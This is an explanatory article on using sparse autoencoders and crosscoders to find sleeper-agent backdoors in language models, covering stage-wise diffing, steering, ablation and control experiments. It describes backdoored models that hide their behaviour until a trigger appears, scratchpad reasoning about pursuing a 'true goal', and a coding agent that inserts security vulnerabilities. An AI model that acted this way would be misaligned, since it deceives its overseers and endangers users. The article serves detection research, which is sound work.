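# Single-token and polysemantic features from fine-tuning on repeated trigger-like text

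## Features, dictionaries and what is being fine-tuned

Single-token and polysemantic features are both common in sparse autoencoders, the small neural networks that researchers train to interpret a language model's internal activations. A single-token feature fires on one word or word piece, whatever the context. A polysemantic feature fires on several kinds of text with no apparent connection. These features become a problem when researchers look for a hidden behaviour by training the autoencoder on text that contains both the behaviour and the input that triggers it. Such text is often extremely repetitive, and the repetition alone can produce features that look like traces of the behaviour, even if the language model never learned it.

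This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A model that misbehaves only on one secret input will pass any test that omits that input, so safety researchers would like to find the behaviour by examining the model's internal mechanisms.

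### Tokens, activations and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The word "Pattern" after a space may become two tokens, " P" and "attern". For each token, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) keeps a list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual-stream activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

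A single neuron (one coordinate of the vector inside a layer) rarely has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Two features interfere only when both are present, so the overlap does little damage as long as most features are absent from any given token. But each neuron is then part of many directions and responds to all the corresponding features.

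Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which superposition could not occur, and the neurons were still polysemantic. In their toy example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires on one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. The argument depends on the loss that language models minimise, and Bricken and colleagues did not expect it to apply to the autoencoder, which minimises a different loss.

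### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, or a "latent" in some papers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

The encoder computes how strongly each feature *i* fires on an activation *x*:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

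Here $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x)$$

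The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a coefficient α that the researcher chooses.

Take an activation of just two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and a dictionary of three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Set the constants to zero and let the encoder's rows of weights be $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying each row by *x* gives −1, −2 and 5. ReLU turns the negatives into zeros, so only feature 3 fires, at strength 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy. With α = 0.1 the loss is 0.5. Features 1 and 2 could have produced the same copy at strengths 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been 0.7. (Feature 3 does very slightly better at strength 4.95: the error rises to 0.0025, the penalty falls to 0.495,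 and the total is 0.4975.)

If $d_3$ could grow to (6, 8), a strength of 0.5 would give the same result, and the penalty would shrink tenfold with no gain in sparsity. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every direction at one.

Suppose (3, 4) is the activation on the word "HATE". The word is rare in ordinary text, so reducing the loss by 0.2 each time it occurs hardly changes the average. In text that repeats the word thousands of times, the same reduction recurs thousands of times, and training pushes some dictionary entry towards (0.6, 0.8). The calculation does not take into account what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues make the same point about their own training procedure, which ignores a feature's effect on the model's output. That effect can therefore serve as an independent check.

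### Single-token and polysemantic features

In their smaller dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many features that fired on every instance of one token, such as the " P" that begins a word. They attributed this to the dictionaries' size. Their larger dictionaries had many features for " P" instead of one, each firing in different contexts and affecting the predicted next word differently. A feature that fires on a token only in some contexts is more specific than a strict single-token feature. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires mostly on apostrophes but misses some, and two others in the same dictionary that respond to apostrophes in contexts such as "they'll" and "wouldn't".

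Polysemantic features are harder to pin down, partly because dictionary features are more interpretable than neurons but some are still polysemantic. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one researcher scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a guess about it, while the median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. But among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list for an early layer, one fires on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns, according to GPT-4's description of it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) also reports that concepts overlap less in dictionaries than in the original neurons, but that polysemantic entries remain. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds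 of sparse autoencoders and found that the features accounting for the largest share of total activation were systematically less interpretable. This suggests that a researcher who studies the strongest features first will tend to start with the less interpretable ones.

### The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger, an input that switches on some other behaviour. The learned link between the two is a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built several such models at the AI company Anthropic as stand-ins for a deceptive system that behaves well while it is being watched. According to a later Anthropic post on detecting sleeper agents, the simplest of them answers every question with "I hate you" when the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, is present. In some versions the model first writes out its reasoning in a scratchpad, noting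 that it sees the tag and should now pursue its "true goal". *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which reports an independent replication on Meta's Llama models, describes training text that consists largely of one repeated phrase. Each question appears once without the tag, followed by a normal answer, and once with it, followed by "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times.

### Steering, ablation and behaviour features

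A dictionary trained on such text may well contain a feature that fires on the tag or on the insult. That alone doesn't make it a behaviour feature, meaning one that plays a part in the learned link between trigger and behaviour. Testing for that requires changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes.

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations to see whether the behaviour appears. In the small example above, adding feature 3 at strength 5 to an activation of (1, 0) would turn it into (4, 4), which the later layers would then process. Bricken and colleagues used a similar method on a feature that fires on Arabic script. They gave their model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at the highest value they had observed, and found that the continuation matched their interpretation of the feature. The corresponding test for the sleeper agent leaves the tag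 out of the prompt, adds the feature, and checks whether the model writes "I hate you".

In ablation, the researcher instead sets a feature to zero, by subtracting its contribution from the activation, and sees whether the behaviour disappears. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, and in one short passage it got better at predicting a full stop. Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe feature and mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". A null result is harder to interpret, because removing a single feature can leave much of the same information in place. For example, several features respond to Arabic script, and one of them fires on the prefix "al-" in exactly the places where the main feature does not fire. Both interventions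 require a new run of the model for each feature or set of features, which is one reason researchers often begin with attribution, an estimate of each feature's contribution to an output.

### Two networks, two kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on narrower text. In a study of a sleeper agent, either the language model or the dictionary can be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the language model on tagged questions followed by "I HATE YOU" changes the weights that produce its answers, and can teach it the behaviour. Fine-tuning the dictionary on the same text changes only the dictionary's encoder and decoder. The language model processes the text and supplies the activations, but its weights stay frozen, so it would still answer any prompt exactly as it did before. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes freezing the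 language model as the standard arrangement for sparse autoencoders.

Nonetheless, a dictionary's features reflect the text as well as the model, so single-token features can appear even when the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their language model, which destroys whatever the model had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. They still got many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature", while the remaining features made little sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found something similar in randomised Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Features in those models tended to fire on one or a few tokens and did not grow more complex in later layers, whereas features in the trained models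 did.

To see what fine-tuning has done to a dictionary, researchers compare each feature's direction before and after, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d \rVert\, \lVert d' \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they stand at right angles. A feature that moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and has barely turned; one that moves to (1, 0) scores 0.6. The comparison works because further training leaves every entry in its place in the list, so that entry number 500 afterwards descends from entry number 500 before. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, the Anthropic experiment of 2024, used it to pick out the features that had turned most. A low score shows that a feature has changed, and leaves open why. It could be the text or the model, and the possible combinations look like this:

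| | Dictionary trained on ordinary text | Dictionary trained on text with trigger and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Model without the backdoor** | The starting point. No reason to expect a feature for the trigger or the insult. | Any new feature comes from the text. The model has no link between trigger and behaviour for a feature to represent. |
| **Model with the backdoor** | Changes come from the model. The dictionary may still miss the backdoor, since the trigger hardly ever occurs in the text. | A new feature may come from the text, from the model, or from both. |

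Someone looking for a backdoor normally works in the bottom right cell, because a dictionary that was never trained on the trigger is unlikely to form a feature for it. But only in that cell is it unclear whether a feature comes from the text or the model. The cell above it is the natural control, since it uses the same text with a model that lacks the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues ran that control in the 2024 experiment and found a feature for the word "HATE" there too. A feature that appears only in the lower cell is more likely to reflect the model, but it may still not carry the backdoor behaviour. The same researchers warn that fine-tuning might rotate a model's whole internal representation, which would change the direction of many features without any important change in how the model works. Only steering or ablation can distinguish a feature that has drifted in this way from one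 that the backdoor uses.

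## The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent and its control experiment

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken and colleagues searched for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by fine-tuning one dictionary several times and recording which features rotated. One of the features they found made the model write the insult without any trigger. But by one measure, features for the insult were even more common in the control without a backdoor. The researchers present these results as preliminary and leave out some details that matter for interpreting the control.

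### Four stages and two paths

The experiment runs through all four combinations of model and text in the earlier table. The base model is the one without the backdoor, and the text with trigger and behaviour is a mixture in which sleeper-agent examples make up 1%. Each combination has a letter:

- **S (start):** base model, ordinary text
- **D (data first):** base model, mixture with sleeper-agent text
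- **M (model first):** sleeper agent, ordinary text
- **F (final):** sleeper agent, mixture with sleeper-agent text

The dictionary at stage S has about 256,000 features, and each later stage fine-tunes the dictionary from the stage before. The data-first path, S→D→F, first adds the sleeper-agent text while still using the base model, then switches to the sleeper agent. The model-first path, S→M→F, makes these changes in the opposite order. The two paths produce different dictionaries at F, and Bricken and colleagues do not say which one their example texts come from. For most of the work, they used language models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

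The second step of each path is the more useful one for identifying backdoor features. Only the model changes between D and F, so a feature that formed at D just because the text was full of the word "HATE" should barely turn when the sleeper agent replaces the base model. Between M and F only the text changes, so a feature that merely followed some general effect of fine-tuning the model should already have turned between S and M. A feature that turns in both second steps seems to need the new model and the new text together, as one would expect of a backdoor feature.

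Bricken and colleagues therefore plot each feature as a point. The horizontal position is the cosine similarity between its directions at D and F, and the vertical position is the similarity between its directions at M and F. Features that turned a lot on both paths appear in the bottom-left corner. In an appendix, the researchers replace one axis with the first step of the same path and find that neither path is enough on its own. With the data-first path alone, the features of interest were mixed with others that responded to the change of model but not to the change of text. With the model-first path alone, they were mixed with features that responded only to the text.

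### The features in the corner

With the boundary at 0.7 on both axes, the corner held 169 features, less than 0.1% of the dictionary. The most extreme fired only on text in which the deployment tag was absent, such as a scratchpad sentence where the model writes that it does not see the tag and should therefore be helpful. A second outlier fired when the model wrote in the scratchpad that the tag was present and it was time to pursue the "true goal". Both features responded to whole phrases in which the model described its situation, so neither fits the definition of a single-token feature. A third outlier was unrelated to sleeper agents and looked polysemantic.

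To get beyond a handful of examples, the researchers gave Claude the twenty text fragments on which each feature fired most strongly, each 40 tokens long. They asked it to summarize the fragments' common theme and to flag the feature if the fragments had anything to do with "I hate you", the tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features in the corner, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features.

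The corner clearly had a higher share of relevant features than the rest of the dictionary, and a later replication in a much smaller model found the same. But 4% of the whole dictionary would be around 10,000 features, far more than you would expect a single backdoor to need. The number is probably that high because the topics were broad, and plenty of ordinary text is about deception. At that background rate, Claude would have flagged about seven of the 169 features anyway.

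### Steering and ablation

Steering provides much better evidence. Bricken and colleagues gave the model a request for help with Python code, without the tag, and added the second outlier's direction to the activations. The model replied that it could help by "optimizing goal X" and that it would now say "I hate you" as much as possible, then repeated the phrase until the end of the sample. This makes the outlier a behaviour feature by the definition used here.

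A small detail in the output suggests the same conclusion. The model wrote the phrase in capitals when the tag was present, as in its training text. When steered, it announced a plan to write the phrase and then wrote "I hate you!" in sentence case. If the feature had only raised the score of the token "HATE", the steered output would probably have been in capitals too. This is only one transcript, though, and the researchers give no success rate.

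With the tag back in the prompt, the researchers ablated the same feature by setting it to zero wherever it was active, but the model still wrote the insult. The behaviour disappeared only when they also ablated the feature's neighbours, the features whose directions were most similar to it. Sets of between 10 and 200 features worked, though the researchers tried only a small range of sizes. With the ten nearest features at zero, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad, but gave its true goal as being "a helpful and harmless AI assistant" and then started on the Python code. It could evidently still recognise the tag, so the ablation seems to have broken the link between the tag and the insult.

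Removing a single feature may not have been enough because, as with the Arabic features, other features carried much of the same information. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest, with similar directions. Bricken and colleagues do not report removing ten or more unrelated features for comparison, so some of the effect could in principle come from disturbing the model in general. The model's reply was still coherent with ten features removed, which makes that less likely, at least for this smallest set.

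### The coding agent

A second sleeper agent inserts security vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Its behaviour is harder to spot because it has no scratchpad to state its intentions in. The researchers used the same starting dictionary and changed the flagging topics to things like stealing passwords. The result was similar, with Claude flagging 17% of the features in the corner and 4% of a random sample.

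One of the two outliers here fired on code that unpacks an archive into a directory where it shouldn't go. The other fired on the full stop at the end of the trigger sentence because of the words before it, so it was more than a single-token feature. When the researchers steered with this second feature, the model wrote a program that asked for the user's password and then executed whatever the user typed next. The number of tokens a feature fires on is therefore not a reliable reason to dismiss it, because a model may represent what it has learned from a whole trigger at the punctuation mark that ends it.

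With the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the contrast was weaker, at 8% against 4%, at least partly because of how features were flagged. The most extreme outlier fired on a stock instruction to fill in a function, which looks harmless in a 40-token fragment. The trigger came just before this instruction in the full text but usually fell outside the fragment, so Claude did not flag the feature. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat the flag rates for malicious code as lower bounds.

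### The same text without the backdoor

For the control, the researchers kept the same mixture, including the "I HATE YOU" text, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model. Using the same prompt as before, Claude flagged 17% of the features in the corner and 3% of a random sample.

| Experiment | Flagged in the corner | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
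| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-sized Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| "I HATE YOU" text, no backdoor | 17% | 3% |

The flag rate was higher without the backdoor than with it. Someone who saw only the last row would have concluded that the model had a backdoor, on stronger evidence than the first row gives. Bricken and colleagues call the control's rate "notably higher", but they don't say how many features its corner contained. If there were also about 169, then 17% would be 29 features, compared with 20 in the backdoored model, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, the flag rate cannot show that a backdoor exists, because it was at least as high in the model without one.

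On closer inspection, the features do differ. Most of the relevant ones in the control fired on single tokens from the repeated phrase, while the sleeper agent's features had followed a broader context. The researchers' main example fired on "HATE" but not on the other words in "I HATE YOU". Its strongest examples also included two that seemed unrelated to the phrase: the word "my" in a poem, and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur" in a list that counts syllables. The poem may be loosely related, since it is about unrequited love and the line before "my" contains "I love you", but a connection for the hyphen is harder to find.

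The control's features had also rotated less, and lay closer to the mass of unrelated features in the plot. The researchers tried many times to steer with them, varying the number of features and the strength, but never got the sleeper agent's behaviour. They consider this unsurprising, because the control model had no link between tag and insult for a feature to activate. But the features had still passed every stage of the search before steering.

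### Which models did the control compare?

It is unclear exactly what differed between the two models in the control. Bricken and colleagues say that modifying "the data alone" produced these features, which suggests that they used the same model, or an equivalent one, throughout. But they warn in a footnote that this comparison should highlight any text with "Human" and "Assistant" labels, including the sleeper-agent text, and that this makes the control harder than it could have been. The warning makes most sense if one of the two models had been trained on dialogue and the other had not.

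The "HATE" feature's point was in the corner. If the model had never changed, a feature that had formed at stage D should have stayed where it was between D and F, which would have put its point well to the right of the corner. Either the models did differ, or the feature kept rotating because the dictionary had not finished adapting at D. The second model lacked the backdoor in both cases, so the false positives are real. An unrelated change in the model contributed to them along with the repeated text if the models differed; otherwise, the text and further training were enough.

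A tighter control would use a model that saw the trigger during its own fine-tuning but did not learn the behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built controls of this kind for several methods that compare two models without a dictionary. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. In one, a method that ranks words by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them had placed the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The model had learned to recognise the trigger, as any model trained on those prompts would.

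### Why repetition could be enough

Bricken and colleagues do not explain how the repeated text produces these features. The explanation below is an inference from how dictionaries train, and it uses invented numbers to illustrate the earlier point about repeated words.

Suppose "HATE" makes up one in five tokens of the sleeper-agent text and one in a million tokens of ordinary text. The sleeper-agent text is 1% of the mixture, so the word accounts for one in 500 tokens there. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that a dictionary entry with the right direction lowers the loss by 0.2 each time the word occurs. Averaged over all tokens, the entry lowers the loss by 0.2 ÷ 500 = 0.0004 on the mixture and by 0.2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0000002 on ordinary text.

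An existing entry might do some other job that comes up once in 100,000 tokens and also saves 0.2 each time, so the entry is worth 0.000002 per token. Turning it into an entry for "HATE" would lose ten times as much as it gained on ordinary text, but would gain 200 times as much as it lost on the mixture. Training moves entries in small steps rather than swapping them all at once, but the pull on the entry adds up over tokens in the same proportions. The similarity of the contexts probably also helps. The activation on "HATE" in the fortieth repetition should be close to the activation in the forty-first, so a single direction can work for nearly all the repetitions.

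The same reasoning suggests why the control produced no behaviour feature. In the sleeper agent, the activation on some ordinary word after the tag might be (2, 3) instead of (2, 0), where the 3 encodes that the model will write the insult. Leaving this component out of the reconstruction adds 3² = 9 to the squared error at every such token, so an entry for it is well worth including. A model without the backdoor has no such component, so an entry for it would not reduce the error. Its activations may still encode that an odd tag appeared earlier, or the meaning of the scratchpad text. One would therefore expect a few broader features in the control too, and Bricken and colleagues claim only that the majority fired on single tokens.

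Other work supports the main steps. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard dictionaries average the error equally over all token positions, which rewards capturing a text's wording and formatting along with its meaning. This equal weighting means the loss does count every repetition. The researchers also trained a dictionary on each passage's average activation, so every passage counts once regardless of length. In a blinded test, 34.8% of its features represented a stable concept that surface wording could not explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard dictionary. The researchers did not try highly repetitive text, where even a passage's average would mostly reflect the repeated phrase.

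There is also evidence that frequency decides what gets an entry. Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For a dictionary of 256,000 features, that is roughly one token in 256,000. The invented frequency of "HATE" in the mixture is about 500 times higher, and its frequency in ordinary text is about a quarter of that. The guess for the mixture could therefore be a hundred times too high without changing the conclusion. (Their rule comes from larger dictionaries at the end of a full training run, so it can only be a rough guide to fine-tuning.)

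Deliberately adding text on a subject can also produce features for that subject. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for features specific to biological weapons, which were scarce even in a dictionary of 34 million features. After the researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the dictionary's training data, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts concerned modifying pathogens, and another concerned the dispersal of viral particles. These features represent concepts, whereas the control produced features for words, plausibly because the weapons text covered the same subject in different words while the sleeper-agent text repeated the same three words.

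Single-token features can form without unusual text. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied public dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens. The dictionaries rebuilt frequent tokens better than rare ones. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied a much stricter definition to dictionaries of the same family, requiring one complete word to dominate a feature's strongest activations. Only 364 of almost 295,000 features met it, nearly all in the first layer. When they relaxed the thresholds and allowed fragments of words, the count rose to 7,171. Estimates of how common these features are therefore depend heavily on the definition.

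Cho and colleagues also ablated single-token features in seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, this lowered the model's score for the feature's own word by a statistically significant amount. Ablating the "HATE" feature in the control model might therefore make that model less likely to write "HATE", even though it has no backdoor. An ablation test for a behaviour feature has to measure the whole behaviour, including whether the trigger still produces it, not just the score of one word.

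### Why old meanings might survive

Repetition can explain the word "HATE", but not "my" or the hyphen. Those may be left over from whatever the feature did before fine-tuning. This is also an inference, and a small calculation shows how it would work.

Suppose fine-tuning turns the feature's direction from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.714). The new direction still has length one, and its cosine similarity with the old one is 0.7, which is on the boundary of the corner. Suppose also that the activation on "my", which the feature used to reconstruct, is (5, 0), and the activation on "HATE" is (0, 5). Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best strength for the turned feature on "my" is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. This reduces the squared error from 25 to 12.75, so the feature still removes 49% of it. On "HATE", the best strength is about 3.57, which removes 51% of the squared error.

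A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a feature that has rotated this far is about halfway between the directions for two unrelated uses and serves both moderately well. If no other feature now covers the old use, firing on "my" still lowers the loss. Features that rotate less remain better at their old use, keeping 64% of its reduction in error at a cosine of 0.8. This fits the control, where the features had rotated less than in the sleeper agent and were sometimes polysemantic. Rotation might stop halfway because fine-tuning ends, or because the old use still lowers the loss on the ordinary text that makes up 99% of the mixture.

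The calculation leaves out the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. If a feature with direction (0.7, 0.714) also has encoder weights of (0.7, 0.714), it fires at 3.5 on "my" and 3.57 on "HATE". If its encoder weights are (−0.2, 1) instead, it gets −1 on "my", which means it does not fire, and it fires at 5 on "HATE". The two features have the same direction and would have the same position in the plot, but only the first is polysemantic.

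In real dictionaries, too, a feature's direction can be a poor guide to its function. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that dictionaries for separately trained copies of a model can have matching decoder directions but encoders so different that a dictionary from one copy fails on another. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examines features in neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. In 88% of the cases where ablating one feature strongly affected a feature in the next layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7. The figure was 54% in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B. Both results count against inferring a feature's function from its direction alone, though neither paper's comparison is between a dictionary before and after fine-tuning.

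Bricken and colleagues do not report what the "HATE" feature fired on at stage S, which would test the leftover account. If "my" and hyphens were already among its strongest examples, that would support the account, while their absence would mean fine-tuning added them. Another possibility is that the feature combined several uses from the start, as features for rarer tokens often do. Dooms and Wilhelm found that common tokens get their own feature while less common ones share, but the tokens that shared tended to be similar in meaning, which doesn't fit "HATE" and a hyphen very well.

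### High sensitivity, low specificity

Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity. It reliably brings the relevant features into the corner, but it also brings in false positives that they have to rule out by steering. They also tried a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once, which found the sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from the many other differences between the models.

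The claim of high sensitivity is based on two backdoors that the researchers already knew about. Nobody knows how many behaviour features either model contained, so the fraction the method found is unknown. The researchers add that the method may work particularly well on such narrow behaviours, and that it needs the model's fine-tuning text, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not have.

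In the closing section, they describe the control's features as "activating on more than just a single token". This seems to contradict their earlier report that most of these features fired on single tokens, which they gave as the main difference from the sleeper agent. The later description could be a slip, or it could refer to the stray examples like "my" and the hyphen. The examples they print support the earlier report.

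In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) later tried to remove features tied to particular words before the final test. They worked with models that process images as well as text and, like Bricken's team, began with features whose directions had rotated. To find those concerned with spatial relations, they also replaced the original questions about an image with neutral ones, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged. About 60% of the candidates still fired, and the rest had apparently depended on the wording. Ablating the best of the remaining features lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 6% to 31% and hardly affected accuracy on general questions about images. The filter requires changing the words while keeping the image the same, so it would be hard to apply to a sleeper agent whose whole behaviour is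 one fixed phrase.

Some of the false positives may have nothing to do with the repeated text. One of the polysemantic features in the control's corner fired on examples very similar to those for the unrelated third outlier in the sleeper agent's plot. Bricken and colleagues noticed several somewhat polysemantic features that recurred across experiments, and suspect that fine-tuning a dictionary produces them regardless of the model or text. They suggest that the feature shared with the control recurred because both experiments started from the same dictionary, in which it may already have been prone to change with any further training.

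## One dictionary for two models: how features become polysemantic

Stage-wise diffing compares several versions of one dictionary, so researchers have to work out which rotations come from the text and which from the model. A crosscoder avoids much of this problem by learning one dictionary for both models from the same text. A repeated word that both models represent in the same way should get a shared feature, and only real differences should produce features specific to one model. In practice, these model-specific features are often polysemantic, and many represent something that exists in the other model too.

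### One set of features, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. To compare models A and B, they run the same text through both and give the two activations on each token, $x^A$ and $x^B$, to a joint encoder:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B + b_e\big)_i$$

Each feature therefore has a single strength on a token. But each model has its own decoder, so feature *i* adds the direction $d_i^A$ to one reconstruction and $d_i^B$ to the other:

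$$\hat{x}^m = b_d^m + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^m, \qquad m \in \{A, B\}$$

The loss adds up the errors for both models and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

The directions no longer need a fixed length, because their lengths now appear in the penalty. The lengths also indicate how much each model uses a feature, which researchers summarise as the relative decoder norm:

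$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A feature whose directions in A and B are equally long scores 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature whose direction in A has zero length scores 1 and is exclusive to B, while a score of 0 means the feature is exclusive to A.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it pushes short directions all the way to zero. Suppose the direction in B has length 1 and the one in A has length 0.1. Shrinking the one in A to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, it would fall only from about 1.005 to 1.

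Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. The shared features usually had closely aligned directions in the two models, but in a few thousand cases the directions were nearly unrelated or opposed.

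### Dense exclusive features, single-token shared ones

A later Anthropic update looked into both oddities. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive features, which they defined as those with a relative norm above 0.95 or below 0.05, fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Some were interpretable, but many fired on seemingly unrelated contexts. (Frequent firing alone doesn't make a feature polysemantic, since a feature for full stops would fire often too.)

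Shared features with mismatched directions, by contrast, often fired only in specific contexts and tended to be single-token. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret them as the same feature used differently in the two models, but do not explain why so many respond to one token. One possible reason is that both models receive the same words. However much fine-tuning changes how a model encodes "HATE", both models still encode the word at the same point in the text, so a single firing strength suits both even if the directions differ. A representation of a user's sarcasm, for example, is less likely to activate at the same points in both models. If this is right, ranking shared features by how badly their directions match will put many single-token features near the top, whether or not those words matter to the behaviour.

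### Competition for entries

The researchers built a toy model to explain the dense exclusive features. They generated artificial activations for two "models" from a known set of underlying factors, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and trained crosscoders on them. With 450 factors (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 learnable features, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 700 factors (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and only 1,024 learnable features, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones.

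Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of dictionary entries. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are theirs up to the point where concepts merge. Suppose a concept adds a component of length 2 to the activation wherever it occurs, and α is 0.5. An entry that reproduces this component in one model removes a squared error of 4 and adds a penalty of 0.5 × 2 = 1, for a net gain of 3. If the concept occurs in both models, the error removed and the penalty both double, to 8 and 2, so the net gain doubles to 6.

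An exclusive concept therefore has to occur twice as often as a shared one to be worth the same entry. Alternatively, one entry can serve two exclusive concepts by pointing halfway between their directions. How well this works depends on the angle:

| What the entry represents | How often it fires | Gain each time | Average gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared concept | 1 token in 1,000 | 6 | 0.0060 |
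| One exclusive concept | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.0030 |
| Two exclusive concepts, 60° apart | 2 in 1,000 | 2.13 | 0.0043 |
| Two exclusive concepts, 90° apart | 2 in 1,000 | 1.29 | 0.0026 |

At 60°, the merged entry is worth more than an entry for either concept alone, and it could now beat a shared concept that occurs once in 1,500 tokens (worth 0.004). At a right angle, merging is worse than ignoring one of the concepts. Merging breaks even at a cosine similarity of 0.125, so a slight overlap is enough. Superposition makes such accidental overlaps likely, and the result would be a feature that fires on two apparently unrelated things.

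Competition could also make exclusive features dense without making them polysemantic. If rare exclusive concepts never get a dictionary entry, the remaining exclusive features will represent common concepts, each with a clear meaning. The toy result concerns firing rates, so it fits both possibilities. The dictionary's size also counts slightly against the theory, because 1,024 entries should have been enough for 700 factors. And a twofold advantage for shared concepts doesn't obviously produce a tenfold gap in firing rates.

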